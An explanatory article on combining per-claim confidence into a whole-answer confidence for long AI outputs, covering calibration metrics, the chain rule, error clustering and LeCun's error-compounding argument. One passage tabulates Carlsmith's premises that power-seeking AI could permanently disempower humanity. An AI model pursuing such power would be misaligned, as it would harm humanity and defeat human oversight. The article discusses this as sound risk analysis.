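# How confidence in a long AI answer relates to confidence in its claims

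## Claims, credences and the questions one number could answer

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often answer a question with several paragraphs containing many claims. A claim here is one statement that can be true or false by itself. A model is usually more reliable on some claims than on others, so researchers try to give each claim a credence, which is a degree of confidence from 0 to 1, read as a probability. Many also want a whole-answer confidence, a single number that a person or a program can use to decide whether to use the answer, check it or throw it away. Researchers have not agreed on how to calculate this number from the credences.

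If an answer makes 20 claims and the credence in each is 0.95, the product rule multiplies the credences to give about 0.36. If the claims are independent, meaning that the truth of one has no bearing on the chances of another, this is the joint probability, the probability that all 20 are true. The minimum rule gives the whole answer the credence of its least certain claim, and the average rule gives it the mean credence. Both are 0.95 here. Since each of the 20 claims has a 5% chance of being wrong, the expected number of errors is one. The three rules measure different things, so the same answer scores 0.95 by two of them but probably contains an error according to the product rule.

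### Splitting an answer into claims

The figure of 20 assumes that someone has split the answer into claims. Most researchers still follow the method of *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). Three AI systems wrote short biographies of 183 people. A language model split each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that each contain one piece of information, and human annotators corrected the split. Other annotators then checked each fact against the English Wikipedia and marked it as supported, not supported or irrelevant. A biography's score is the share of all its facts that were marked as supported.

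Whole sentences would have been too coarse a unit to assess. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and about 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Some earlier evaluators required support for everything in an answer, so an answer that was two-thirds right and one that was one-tenth right would both score zero.

The biographies averaged 26 to 41 facts, depending on the system, and human checking cost about $4 per biography. So Min and colleagues also automated the work. One model split each biography into facts, and another read passages from Wikipedia and judged each fact true or false. The best automated variants came within two percentage points of the human score.

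Since then, much work has gone into splitting text into claims. A reader can't check "she won it again in 1911" without knowing that "she" is Marie Curie and "it" is the Nobel Prize. *TriQua* (2026) lists several systems that add this context in a separate rewriting step (SAFE, Molecular Facts, DnDScore) and others that rewrite while they split (Factcheck-GPT, VeriScore). Claimify, a 2025 framework, grades the split by whether the text implies each claim, whether each claim makes sense out of context, and whether the claims together cover the text.

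There is no single correct way to divide free text into claims, and a different division can change any score that counts them. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks whose long answers have natural parts, such as the entries of a matrix product. If the right entry is 135, scoring character by character would give partial credit to −130, while scoring the matrix as a whole would not show which entries the model got right.

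### Where the credences come from

The simplest way to get a credence is to ask the model for one. *I-CALM* (2026) uses a prompt for a number between 0 and 1, to four decimal places. That is probably too precise. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) kept two models' answers to trivia questions fixed and asked for confidence again in equivalent words. The reported confidence changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, which moved 4% to 9% of the answers across a cut-off of 0.8. They also had one model write five biographical claims about each of 20 people and give its confidence in each claim. Mean confidence was 0.92 for claims that Wikipedia supported and 0.83 for claims that it contradicted. That gap is not large, but the evidence is thin because Wikipedia contradicted only five claims.

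Token probabilities are a second source. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each one. The usual summary for a claim of n tokens is the geometric mean, exp((1/n) Σ log pₜ), where pₜ is the probability of token t. This is the nth root of the product of the probabilities, so three tokens at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 give the cube root of 0.405, about 0.74. Taking the root keeps long claims from scoring low merely because they are long. The result measures how predictable the wording was. A true claim with five natural phrasings can score low because its probability is spread over all five, while a popular misconception can score high because its wording is predictable. Many commercial models don't expose these probabilities to outsiders.

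The third source is repetition. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and the claim's score is the share of these new answers that contain it. A claim that appears in 9 of 10 scores 0.9. Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, use this frequency in a weighted mix with one of the other two signals. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, replace the yes-or-no count with probabilities. They use a separate model to estimate how likely each new answer is to imply the claim, then average the estimates.

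Agreement between answers cannot reveal an error that a model repeats every time. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, three fresh answers all repeated the mistake for four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. In *DECK*, Chauhan (2026) sorts errors by the signal that would catch them. Low agreement catches a wrong answer that changes from sample to sample, even if its tokens were probable. If a wrong answer recurs but has low token probabilities, only the probabilities catch it. Neither signal catches a memorised misconception that the model repeats with high token probabilities. Chauhan's experiments used short answers, but a single biography could easily contain different types of error, such as a common myth and an invented date.

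A raw score from any of these sources is therefore not necessarily a credence. Abbasli and colleagues fit a rescaling curve on claims they already know to be true or false, then apply it to the raw scores before treating them as probabilities.

### Testing the credences

Stated confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the claims are true. About 80% of claims given a confidence of 0.8, for example, should be true. A reader who accepts a claim with a calibrated confidence of 0.85 takes a 15% chance of being wrong.

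Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to five claims, four of them true, and 0.6 to five others, three of them true. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between mean confidence and the share of claims that are true, taken over groups of claims with similar confidence and weighted by group size. The gaps here are 0.1 and 0, so the ECE is 0.05. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Here it is 0.205, and lower is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. Here it is 13/21, or 0.62, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation.

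If all ten claims instead get a confidence of 0.7, the ECE falls to zero, which looks perfect, because seven of the ten are true. But the AUROC drops to 0.5, and the confidences no longer help anyone find the three false claims. The Brier score barely moves, to 0.21. This happens in practice. King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, tested a method based on token probabilities that seemed well calibrated but separated successes from failures at close to chance level. *BITEM at the NTCIR-19 R2C2 Task* (2026) reports a case where the AUROC was below chance, at 0.463. Of the 13 answers with a confidence below 50 out of 100, 12 were correct. The stated confidences in the trivia test did far better, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for the two models, against 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement among samples.

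Amit and colleagues point out that a model can earn a high AUROC over a pool of many long answers by being more confident on easy questions than on hard ones. Its confidence scores may still fail to separate the good claims from the bad ones within any single answer, which is what the reader needs.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their actual credence. For a forecaster with a credence of 0.7, the expected Brier penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1. If the penalty were instead the plain distance between report and outcome, the expected penalties would be 0.42 and 0.30, so the forecaster would do better by exaggerating.

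### Four things a whole-answer number could measure

All these tests compare confidence with a fact. For a single claim, that fact is whether the claim is true, but for a whole answer, someone first has to define what makes it right. There are at least four possible definitions.

A single number could give the probability that every claim in the answer is true. An editor who plans to print the answer unchecked has reason to want this number. The usual proposal is the product rule, which multiplies the probabilities of the individual claims. The result is the joint probability if the claims are independent, but it may not be if they aren't. OpenAI has compared its models by a similar standard. On financial, medical and legal prompts, responses with at least one factual error were about 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with the older GPT-5.5 Instant, according to DataNorth's *OpenAI updates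 GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna*.

A reader who wants general background can tolerate one wrong date in 20, and may only want to know what share of the answer is true. The usual proposal for this is the average rule, since the mean credence is the share of claims one should expect to be true. FActScore measures that share after the answer is written, by checking its claims against Wikipedia. Averaging is also the common default in software. Bouchard and colleagues use it as their main method, and Abbasli and colleagues use either the mean or the minimum.

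Often, though, the user wants one thing from the answer and the rest is secondary. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) compares two responses about the planets. One says there are nine. The other gives the right number but mixes up Earth and Venus in the order. Both score equally high on the share of true claims, but only the first gets the user's main question wrong. If the measure is whether the main conclusion is true, the natural proposal is to report the credence of the claim that states it, without combining it with any others. Abbasli and colleagues recommend something close to this for DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. They advise extracting claims from the final answer alone, because averaging over every claim in the reasoning dilutes the signal about the final answer.

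The last candidate is that no error is serious enough to mislead the user in making a decision. Whether an error is that serious depends on the user as much as on the text. A wrong year of death does no harm in most uses of a writer's biography, but it matters a lot to someone working out when the copyright in the books expires, since in many countries the term runs from the author's death. The minimum rule is the usual proposal for this question. Bouchard and colleagues, who otherwise favour averaging, grant that the minimum may suit high-risk uses, where the aim is to flag any claim that might lack support.

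Another option is to give important claims more weight. *MAD-Fact* (2025) divides the total weight of the true claims by the total weight of all claims. Suppose one of the 20 claims has a weight of 10 and the others each have a weight of 1. A single error lowers the score to 19/29, about 66%, if it is in the heavy claim, but only to 28/29, about 97%, if it is in any other. This weighted share reflects the stakes better than a plain share does, but it is still not the probability that the answer is free of serious errors.

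The difference shows up in real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives two error rates for each of four models in its chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. For o3, 12.7% of claims were incorrect and 22.0% of responses had at least one major incorrect claim. For GPT-4o, the figures were 12.9% and 20.6%. GPT-4o did slightly worse by the first measure and slightly better by the second, so which of the two was more reliable depends on the measure. The chance that a response contains any error, major or minor, is a third quantity. An o3 response contained about nine claims, and if each had an independent 12.7% chance of being incorrect, roughly 70% of such responses would contain at least one error.

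### Lists, derivations and alternative supports

How the claims depend on one another matters too. A biography is close to a list of separate facts, since it can get the place of birth wrong and the prize right. But Min and colleagues found that some facts lost their relevance because they built on an earlier, unsupported one. They also found that accuracy fell towards the end of the biographies, and thought this was partly because earlier errors led to later ones.

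The conclusion of a derivation depends on every step. King and colleagues treat the work of AI agents, models that carry out a task over many actions, in roughly the same way. They have a model split the claim that the agent succeeded into claims that are each necessary and together sufficient, in up to five levels. If the task is to fix a bug in a program, for instance, the claims might be that the reported bug is gone and that no new defects have appeared. A model then rates each of the final claims against the record of what the agent did. The confidence in success is the product of these ratings, on the simplifying assumption that the claims are independent. With 20 such claims at 0.95 each, that confidence would be 0.36. Even if 95% of the requirements were probably met, a program that failed one of them would still be broken.

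The conclusion of a mathematical argument can be true even if one of the steps is false. If the steps together imply the conclusion, the conclusion is at least as probable as all the steps being true.

When a conclusion has alternative supports, the product of their credences understates the confidence it deserves. Suppose an answer concludes that a volcano erupted in a certain year, and cites a ship's log, a layer of ash in an ice core and a village's petition for tax relief. The claim about any one of these, if true, is enough to establish the date. If each claim has a credence of 0.8, the product is 0.51, and the minimum and the average are both 0.8. But the conclusion loses its support only if all three claims are false, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 if they are independent. The probability that at least one support holds is therefore 0.992. A fourth support at 0.8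 would lower the product but raise the confidence that the conclusion deserves. The usual proposal for this structure is to multiply the doubts instead of the credences. The result depends heavily on independence, since three documents that copy a single source amount to one support.

An answer can also go wrong by leaving something out, even when each of its claims is true. *FActScore* includes a largely accurate biography of Mary I of England that omits how she returned to the line of succession and came to the throne. The question-answering system in *BITEM at the NTCIR-19 R2C2 Task* had the same problem with questions that call for a complete list. Every supporting fact was true, but none of them established that the list was complete. A rule for combining claim credences can account for such an omission only if someone adds "this list is complete" as a further claim with its own credence.

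## The probability that every claim is true

An editor who plans to print an answer unchecked needs to know the probability that every claim in it is true, which can't be calculated from the confidence in each claim alone. For 20 claims at 0.95 each, multiplying the probabilities gives 0.36, but the true figure can be anywhere from 0 to 0.95, depending on whether errors tend to occur in the same answers or in different ones.

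### From the chain rule to the product rule

The conditional probability P(B | A) is the probability of B given that A is true. By definition it equals P(A and B) / P(A), so P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). To add a claim C, treat "A and B" as one claim and repeat the step, which gives P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B). Continuing to n claims gives the chain rule:

P(all n true) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁, A₂) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁)

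The chain rule holds for any claims in any order, as long as the conditions have a probability above zero. If the claims are independent, learning that earlier claims are true doesn't change the probability of later ones, so the chain rule becomes the product rule.

Suppose an answer contains the claims that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in March 1932 and that it opened in 1932, with credences of 0.90 and 0.95. Multiplying the credences gives 0.855, which is too low because it counts the doubt about the year twice. If the bridge opened in March 1932, it certainly opened in 1932, so the chain rule gives 0.90 × 1 = 0.90 as the probability that both claims are true.

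King and colleagues, who multiply ratings of the separate requirements of an agent's task, acknowledge this problem. They describe an alternative based on the chain rule, in which a model rates each requirement assuming the earlier ones hold. They rejected it because the questions would be more complicated and the model's answers might give a different product for each ordering, whereas true conditional probabilities give the same product in every order. Their method, which uses the simple product, was still better calibrated than the others they tested on agents.

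### Bounds that hold under any dependence

Some limits hold however the claims depend on one another. If all the claims are true, then the least certain one is true, so the joint probability cannot exceed the smallest credence. For a lower limit, call 1 minus the credence the doubt about a claim. The probability that at least one claim is false is at most the sum of the doubts, because the sum counts a case with three errors three times. Writing pᵢ for the credence in claim i:

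max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ)) ≤ P(all true) ≤ min pᵢ

These are the Fréchet bounds. In the 20-claim example, the doubts add up to 20 × 0.05 = 1, so the lower bound is 0 and the upper bound is 0.95. Both are possible when each claim is true 95% of the time. The probability that every claim is true is 0 if every answer contains exactly one error, and 0.95 if 5% of answers are wrong in every claim and the rest are fully correct.

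The joint probability is guaranteed to be at least 0.9 only if the doubts add up to at most 0.1. If that doubt is spread equally over 20 claims, each needs a credence of 0.995. Assuming independence lowers this only slightly, to 0.9947, the twentieth root of 0.9. When the total doubt is small, the product of the credences is close to the lower bound, and the range of possible joint probabilities is narrow, here 0.9 to 0.995. Dependence matters most when the doubts add up to a lot, as in the original example.

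The lower bound also limits how doubtful the conclusion of a valid argument can be. The conclusion is true whenever all the premises are, so it is at least as probable as the premises taken together, and its doubt cannot exceed the sum of their doubts. This result is associated with the philosopher Ernest Adams, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits Patrick Suppes with establishing it in 1966. No tighter bound is possible when the premises are consistent and the conclusion depends on every one of them.

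In *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* (1975), Adams and Levine point out that if an argument needs all its premises and each has a doubt of ε, then 1/ε premises are enough that they no longer guarantee the conclusion a probability above zero. For a doubt of 0.05, that is 20 premises, the number of claims in the example. A longer argument needs redundancy, so that its conclusion can still hold when some premises are false.

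Their example is a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 say they are Democrats. The conclusion that exactly 629 are Democrats follows from the 1,000 reports, but it is unsafe because it depends on every one of them. If each report has a 1% chance of being wrong, those chances add up to 10, so the conclusion's guaranteed minimum probability is zero. The conclusion that at least 600 are Democrats is much safer, because it can fail only if at least 30 of the 629 reports are wrong. The expected number of errors among them is 6.29, so the probability of 30 or more is at most 6.29/30, or 21%. The conclusion is therefore at least 79% probable, whether or not the errors are independent.

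The same reasoning applies to the volcano whose date rests on a ship's log, an ice core and a tax petition, any one of which would be enough. With a credence of 0.8 in each, the date has a probability of at least 0.8 however the sources are related. A probability of 0.992 requires independence. Adams and Levine regard independence as an assumption about the world, which logic alone cannot supply. They call an argument "deceptively deductive" if it is valid but the logical bounds give its conclusion no guarantee, so that it is convincing only to someone who assumes that the errors are independent.

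A model's credences may not obey these rules exactly. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends the rule for adding doubts to credences that break it by up to δ at each step. For example, if the starting claim has a doubt of 0.02, each of ten steps adds one premise with a doubt of 0.01, and δ is 0.005, then the final doubt is at most 0.02 + 10 × (0.01 + 0.005) = 0.17. Credences that violate the exact bounds also expose their holder to a set of bets that loses money whatever is true.

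### When the model knows some topics better than others

A more realistic kind of dependence arises when a model knows some topics well and others badly. Suppose that with probability 0.9 it knows the topic, and each claim then has a 0.99 chance of being true. Otherwise each claim has a 0.59 chance. Within each case, the claims are independent. The overall credence in any one claim is

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95,

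the same as before. But the joint probability for 20 claims is

0.9 × 0.99²⁰ + 0.1 × 0.59²⁰ ≈ 0.74,

about twice the product. Nearly all of it comes from the familiar topics, since 0.59²⁰ is only about 0.00003.

The results differ because the product rule uses 0.95 for every claim, while the chain rule uses the probability of each claim given that the earlier ones are true. Each true claim is evidence that the model knows the topic, so this probability rises from 0.95 at the start to 0.965 after one true claim and 0.987 after five.

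This is not peculiar to the numbers chosen. Let θ be the chance that a claim is true given how well the model knows the topic, so that θ varies from topic to topic. The overall credence in a claim is the mean of θ, written E[θ], and the joint probability of n claims is E[θⁿ]. Jensen's inequality states that for a convex function, one whose graph curves upwards, the mean of the function is at least the function of the mean. The function xⁿ is convex between 0 and 1, so

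E[θⁿ] ≥ (E[θ])ⁿ.

The proof uses the fact that a convex curve never falls below any of its tangents. If m is the mean of θ, the tangent to θⁿ at m gives θⁿ ≥ mⁿ + n mⁿ⁻¹(θ − m). Taking the mean of both sides removes the last term, because θ − m averages zero, and leaves E[θⁿ] ≥ mⁿ. For two claims, the gap between the joint probability and the product equals the variance of θ. The variance here is 0.0144, which raises the joint probability from 0.9025 to 0.9169.

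The proof assumes that knowing the topic affects all the claims equally. It also holds for unequal effects, as long as they go in the same direction. If the same factor made one claim more reliable and another less reliable, the joint probability could fall below the product of the individual probabilities.

So knowing that a model's claims are perfectly calibrated isn't enough to tell how often every claim in an answer is true. The table shows four ways to distribute errors over 1,000 answers of 20 claims each. In every row, 1,000 of the 20,000 claims are false, so a credence of 0.95 in each claim is calibrated.

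| Where the errors fall | Answers with no error |
|---|---|
| One in every answer | 0 |
| Independently | about 358 |
| 820 in the 100 answers on unfamiliar topics, 180 in the other 900 | about 736 |
| All in 50 answers that are wrong throughout | 950 |

A calibration test on single claims gives the same result for all four rows. Telling them apart requires checking whole answers and counting how many are free of errors.

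Credences that varied by topic would also help. If the model could distinguish familiar topics from unfamiliar ones, it could give each claim a credence of 0.99 on a familiar topic and 0.59 on an unfamiliar one. Those credences would also be calibrated, and their product would be correct for each answer, at about 0.82 on familiar topics and almost zero on unfamiliar ones. The claims were dependent only because the model gave the same credence of 0.95 on both kinds of topic.

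### Can clustered errors lower the joint probability?

By contrast, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Epistemic Stability* that when errors cluster, the probability that an output is fully correct can be lower than pⁿ, where p is the accuracy of each of n items, because one wrong assumption sets off a cascade of errors. They did not measure how errors were correlated.

A cascade of this kind cannot have that effect. In a cascade, a claim is more likely to be true if all the earlier claims are true than if one of them is false. Its overall probability is a weighted average of its probabilities in those two cases, so it is no higher than its probability when all the earlier claims are true. The chain rule multiplies these conditional probabilities, while the product rule multiplies the overall ones, so the joint probability is at least as large as the product.

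Suppose each of 20 claims has a 0.95 chance of being true if all earlier claims are true, and a 0.5 chance otherwise. The probability that all 20 are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The 0.5 doesn't affect this probability because it applies only to answers that already contain an error, but these cascading errors lower the average accuracy of the claims to 0.79. Someone who raised that average to the twentieth power would predict that fewer than 1% of answers were fully correct, when in fact 36% would be.

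Freeman and colleagues' warning does hold in some odd cases. Imagine 30 answers with three claims each. All three claims are true in 3 answers, two in 15, one in 6 and none in 6, with no claim favoured over the others. Each claim is true in half the answers. Any two claims are both false in 8 answers, slightly more than the 7.5 expected under independence, so errors cluster in pairs. Yet only 3 answers are fully correct, fewer than the 3.75 expected under independence. Errors that cluster in pairs therefore don't guarantee that the product is too low, whereas a shared cause or a cascade does.

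### Evidence that errors cluster

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) had open models write long factual answers and used Claude with web search to label each claim as supported or unsupported. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the model with 8 billion parameters, the ratio was 1.71, and 29% of claims after a supported one were unsupported, which implies about 50% after an unsupported one.

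Those two rates give a rough idea of the effect on the joint probability. If each claim depended only on the one before it, about 63% of claims would be supported in the long run. The chain rule would then give a ten-claim passage a 2.9% chance of being fully supported. The product rule would give 1.1%, which is too low by a factor of nearly three.

The ratio does not show that one error causes the next. In the example of familiar and unfamiliar topics, a claim is false 34% of the time after a false claim and 3.5% of the time after a true one, even though no error causes another. Chakrabarti partly controls for differences in difficulty by looking separately at answers that contain both supported and unsupported claims, but difficulty can still vary among those answers. A second experiment provides stronger evidence that errors cause later errors. In the text between an unsupported claim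 and the next claim, Chakrabarti steered the model away from tokens on which it disagreed unusually strongly with a stronger model. This prevented 21% to 60% of the unsupported claims that would have followed.

Amit and colleagues also found that errors tend to follow earlier errors, and that the earlier errors are one cause of the later ones. Across more than 50 models, once 15% of the earlier parts of an answer were wrong, later parts were right only about half the time. To test whether errors cause more errors, they had a model replace each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner, A with T and C with G, a task in which no letter of the correct answer depends on any other. They then added or fixed errors in the letters the model had already written and had it write the next letter again. Adding errors lowered its accuracy more than fixing them raised it. The share of correct letters in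 everything written so far mattered about twice as much as the share in the last ten.

An experiment with biographies gave a different result. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), researchers put errors in the first sentence a model wrote, such as a wrong date of birth for Harrison Ford, and let the model continue. Factual precision, the share of facts that are correct, fell by 14.13% in the first sentence but only 0.5% in the second. The researchers concluded that spreading errors are not the main reason longer answers are less accurate.

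The type of error may explain the disagreement. A wrong birthday has little bearing on which films an actor made, but a string of wrong letters sets a pattern that the model can continue. Chakrabarti studied errors that the models had made themselves, which may also reflect missing information in a way that planted errors do not. The product of the claims' individual probabilities is too low an estimate of the joint probability whether errors cluster because one leads to another or because the model has more information about some people than others.

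Accuracy can also fall over the course of an answer. In one of Chakrabarti's tests, the rate of unsupported claims for the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, rose from about 11% to roughly 28% by the end, a relative increase of 153%. The smallest model's rate started at 63% and had a relative increase of 14%. Chakrabarti concludes that larger models are less reliable in this respect, but their relative increases are greater largely because their starting rates are low. The largest model's rate rose by 17 percentage points, less than the 23-point rise for the model with 4 billion parameters. A joint probability calculation shouldn't apply accuracy measured on the opening claims to the whole answer.

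An AI agent's later work often builds directly on its earlier work. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) traces errors through systems that search the web and write research reports. In the Gemini and OpenAI systems, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the early stage. An open-source system had fewer early sources of error, and over 40% of its errors came late. The researchers inferred the links between errors from whether one claim implied or relied on another, so the links show possible dependence rather than proven causation.

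Evidence from mathematical reasoning is weaker. *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* (2025) estimates how much information three small models' responses contained about the correct answers to school maths problems. The estimated information loss grew faster than linearly with response length. But harder problems tend to need longer solutions, so length may not have caused the loss.

### LeCun's argument that long outputs must fail

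Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta, uses the product rule to argue that today's language models have no future. These models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) defines e as the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. He calls this decline "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

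Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens when the per-token error rate e is 1%, and about every 700 when e is 0.1%. Miranda notes that the formula assumes the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and the model cannot recover from them.

LeCun's argument can be made without assuming that errors are independent, although much of the debate concerns that assumption. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun himself called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. Let eₜ be the chance of an error at token t, given that everything before it is correct. By the chain rule, the probability of an error-free answer is exactly (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ), whatever happens after the first error. The argument does depend on whether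 eₜ stays above some fixed level and whether an error is final.

If eₜ falls fast enough, long answers need not fail. With eₜ = 0.01/t², for instance, the probability of an error-free answer never drops below about 0.98, however long the answer gets. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that something like this happens for most tokens. They cite research in which only about 9% of tokens depended strongly on distant context, and suggest that the rest become easier to predict as text accumulates. Their formula gives k key tokens one error rate and the other n − k tokens a much lower one:

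P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

At a uniform error rate of 1% per token, a 1,000-token answer would have a 0.004% chance of being correct. If only 20 key tokens can be wrong, each with a 5% error rate, the chance is 36%, but errors still compound, over claims instead of tokens. Arbuzov and colleagues expect the number of key tokens, k, to grow more slowly than the answer, and perhaps to stop growing. This could be true of an argument that rests on a few decisions, but it seems unlikely for a biography, where twice the length usually means about twice as many facts. They call their account a synthesis, and nobody has yet measured k and the error rates of key and other tokens together on one benchmark.

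The results of Amit and colleagues favour LeCun on this point. With the share of earlier errors held fixed, accuracy in the DNA task fell as the answer grew, but 95% of the fall came within the first 67 letters, and accuracy then levelled off. If the error rate settles above zero, the probability that the whole answer is correct still decays exponentially with length.

A better reply is that a model can recover from its errors. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs Are Doomed* points out that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer, notice the mistake and correct it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. Miranda proposes a model with two states, on track and off track, in which a system that has gone off track has some chance of returning at each step. If the chance of going off track is 1% and the chance of returning is 10%, the probability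 of being on track levels off at about 91%, however long the text gets. Miranda expects this model to suit systems with a verifier, such as a program that checks each step of a proof and lets the system try again, but reports no results.

Majumdar (2026) reaches a related conclusion mathematically in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*. The accumulated error has an upper limit when each part of an output depends mainly on nearby parts, but a lower limit when distant parts depend on one another. In the second case, occasional checks by a perfect verifier reduce the error. Majumdar places code in the first group and free-form writing in the second. This is a simplification, since a program may call a function defined hundreds of lines earlier.

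If the probability covers only the final conclusion, a model can make a mistake and correct it later without harm. But when it covers every claim in the finished text, a false claim on page one still counts unless the model deletes or revises it. For a list of facts with a steady error rate and no revision, LeCun's formula is about right if n is the number of claims. If each claim has a 0.95 probability of being true, the probability that all of them are true is 0.36 for 20 independent claims and 0.13 for 40. This doesn't mean the models are doomed, because the error rate can come down and many tasks allow checking. LeCun repeated in September 2025 that they are doomed, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, and Brown University (2026) reports that he still sees the approach as essentially a dead end.

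### The multiple-stage fallacy

People also multiply probabilities to forecast events that require several things to happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, calls a common misuse of this method the multiple-stage fallacy. A forecaster splits an event into many stages, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies them into a tiny number. Yudkowsky's best-known example is a 2015 article by the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50% each, the product was about 2%. Trump won the nomination, and although a single outcome cannot refute a 2% forecast, the reasoning had a weakness. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so his chance at the fifth should be higher.

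Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) uses the method more carefully. Carlsmith, a philosopher, estimated the probability that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He gave each premise in his argument a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building capable AI systems that plan and act strategically becomes possible and affordable | 0.65 | 0.65 |
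| There are strong incentives to build them | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Making them safe from unintended power-seeking is much harder than making unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 0.40 | 0.054 |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.051 |

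Multiplying the six credences gives about 5%. Because the credences are conditional, this follows from the chain rule and doesn't require the claims to be independent, so anyone who accepts the six credences has to accept the result.

The objection can therefore only be to the numbers. Yudkowsky argues that people struggle to fully imagine that the earlier stages have happened, so they raise the later credences too little. He says they also avoid numbers close to 1, and each credence set too low reduces the product. Adding five percentage points to each of Carlsmith's premises would raise the product to 8.4%, and subtracting five would lower it to 3.0%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

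Another part of the objection is that an event may happen in ways the list of stages leaves out. Multiplying the stages' probabilities then gives the probability of only one way, so the event is at least that likely.

The same mistake is easy to make with long AI answers. King and colleagues have a model rate each claim in a separate call and tell it to judge that claim alone, so it is never asked to assume that the others are true. Asking for its credence in each claim given that the earlier ones are true would match the chain rule, but the model would have to raise its credence by the right amount. In the example of familiar and unfamiliar topics, the credence should rise from 0.95 to 0.987 after five true claims. If the model kept answering 0.95, the product would again be 0.36 instead of the correct 0.74.

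## The preface and lottery paradoxes: believing each claim but not all of them

Few readers assign probabilities to what they read. They either believe a claim or they don't, an attitude that philosophers call outright belief. If a reader believes whatever is probable enough, they can believe each of 20 claims without believing that all 20 are true, since each claim may have a probability of 0.95 when the probability that all are true is only 0.36. Two puzzles from the 1960s, the lottery and preface paradoxes, show how hard this is to reconcile with principles that most people readily accept.

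### Kyburg's lottery and Makinson's preface

Henry Kyburg, an American philosopher of probability, presented the lottery paradox at a meeting of logicians in 1959 and published it in 1961, in the middle of his book *Probability and the Logic of Rational Belief*. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, quotes a later version from 1970. Its steps are these:

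1. A fair lottery has a million tickets, and exactly one will win.
2. It is reasonable to accept a claim that is probable enough, and 0.999999 is surely enough.
3. So it is reasonable to accept that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on for every ticket.
4. If it is reasonable to accept each of two claims, it is reasonable to accept their conjunction, the claim that both are true.
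5. So it is reasonable to accept that every ticket will lose, which contradicts step 1.

Step 4, extended to any number of claims, is called closure under conjunction. Kyburg rejected it as a general rule and joked that people who insist on it everywhere suffer from "conjunctivitis". One could reject step 2 instead and accept only what is certain. Kyburg replied in 1963 that this standard would leave people with almost no beliefs about the world.

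David Makinson was a graduate student, unaware of Kyburg's work, when he came across the preface paradox in 1964. He was reading a textbook on the foundations of mathematics whose author, after the usual thanks, conceded that errors must remain. Makinson's short note of 1965 in the journal *Analysis* needs no probabilities:

1. The author believes each statement in the book, s₁ to sₙ, and has good reason to.
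2. The author also has good reason to believe that at least one of them is false.
3. If at least one is false, then "s₁ and s₂ and … and sₙ" is false, so the author's n + 1 beliefs cannot all be true.
4. Yet the author has done nothing unreasonable.

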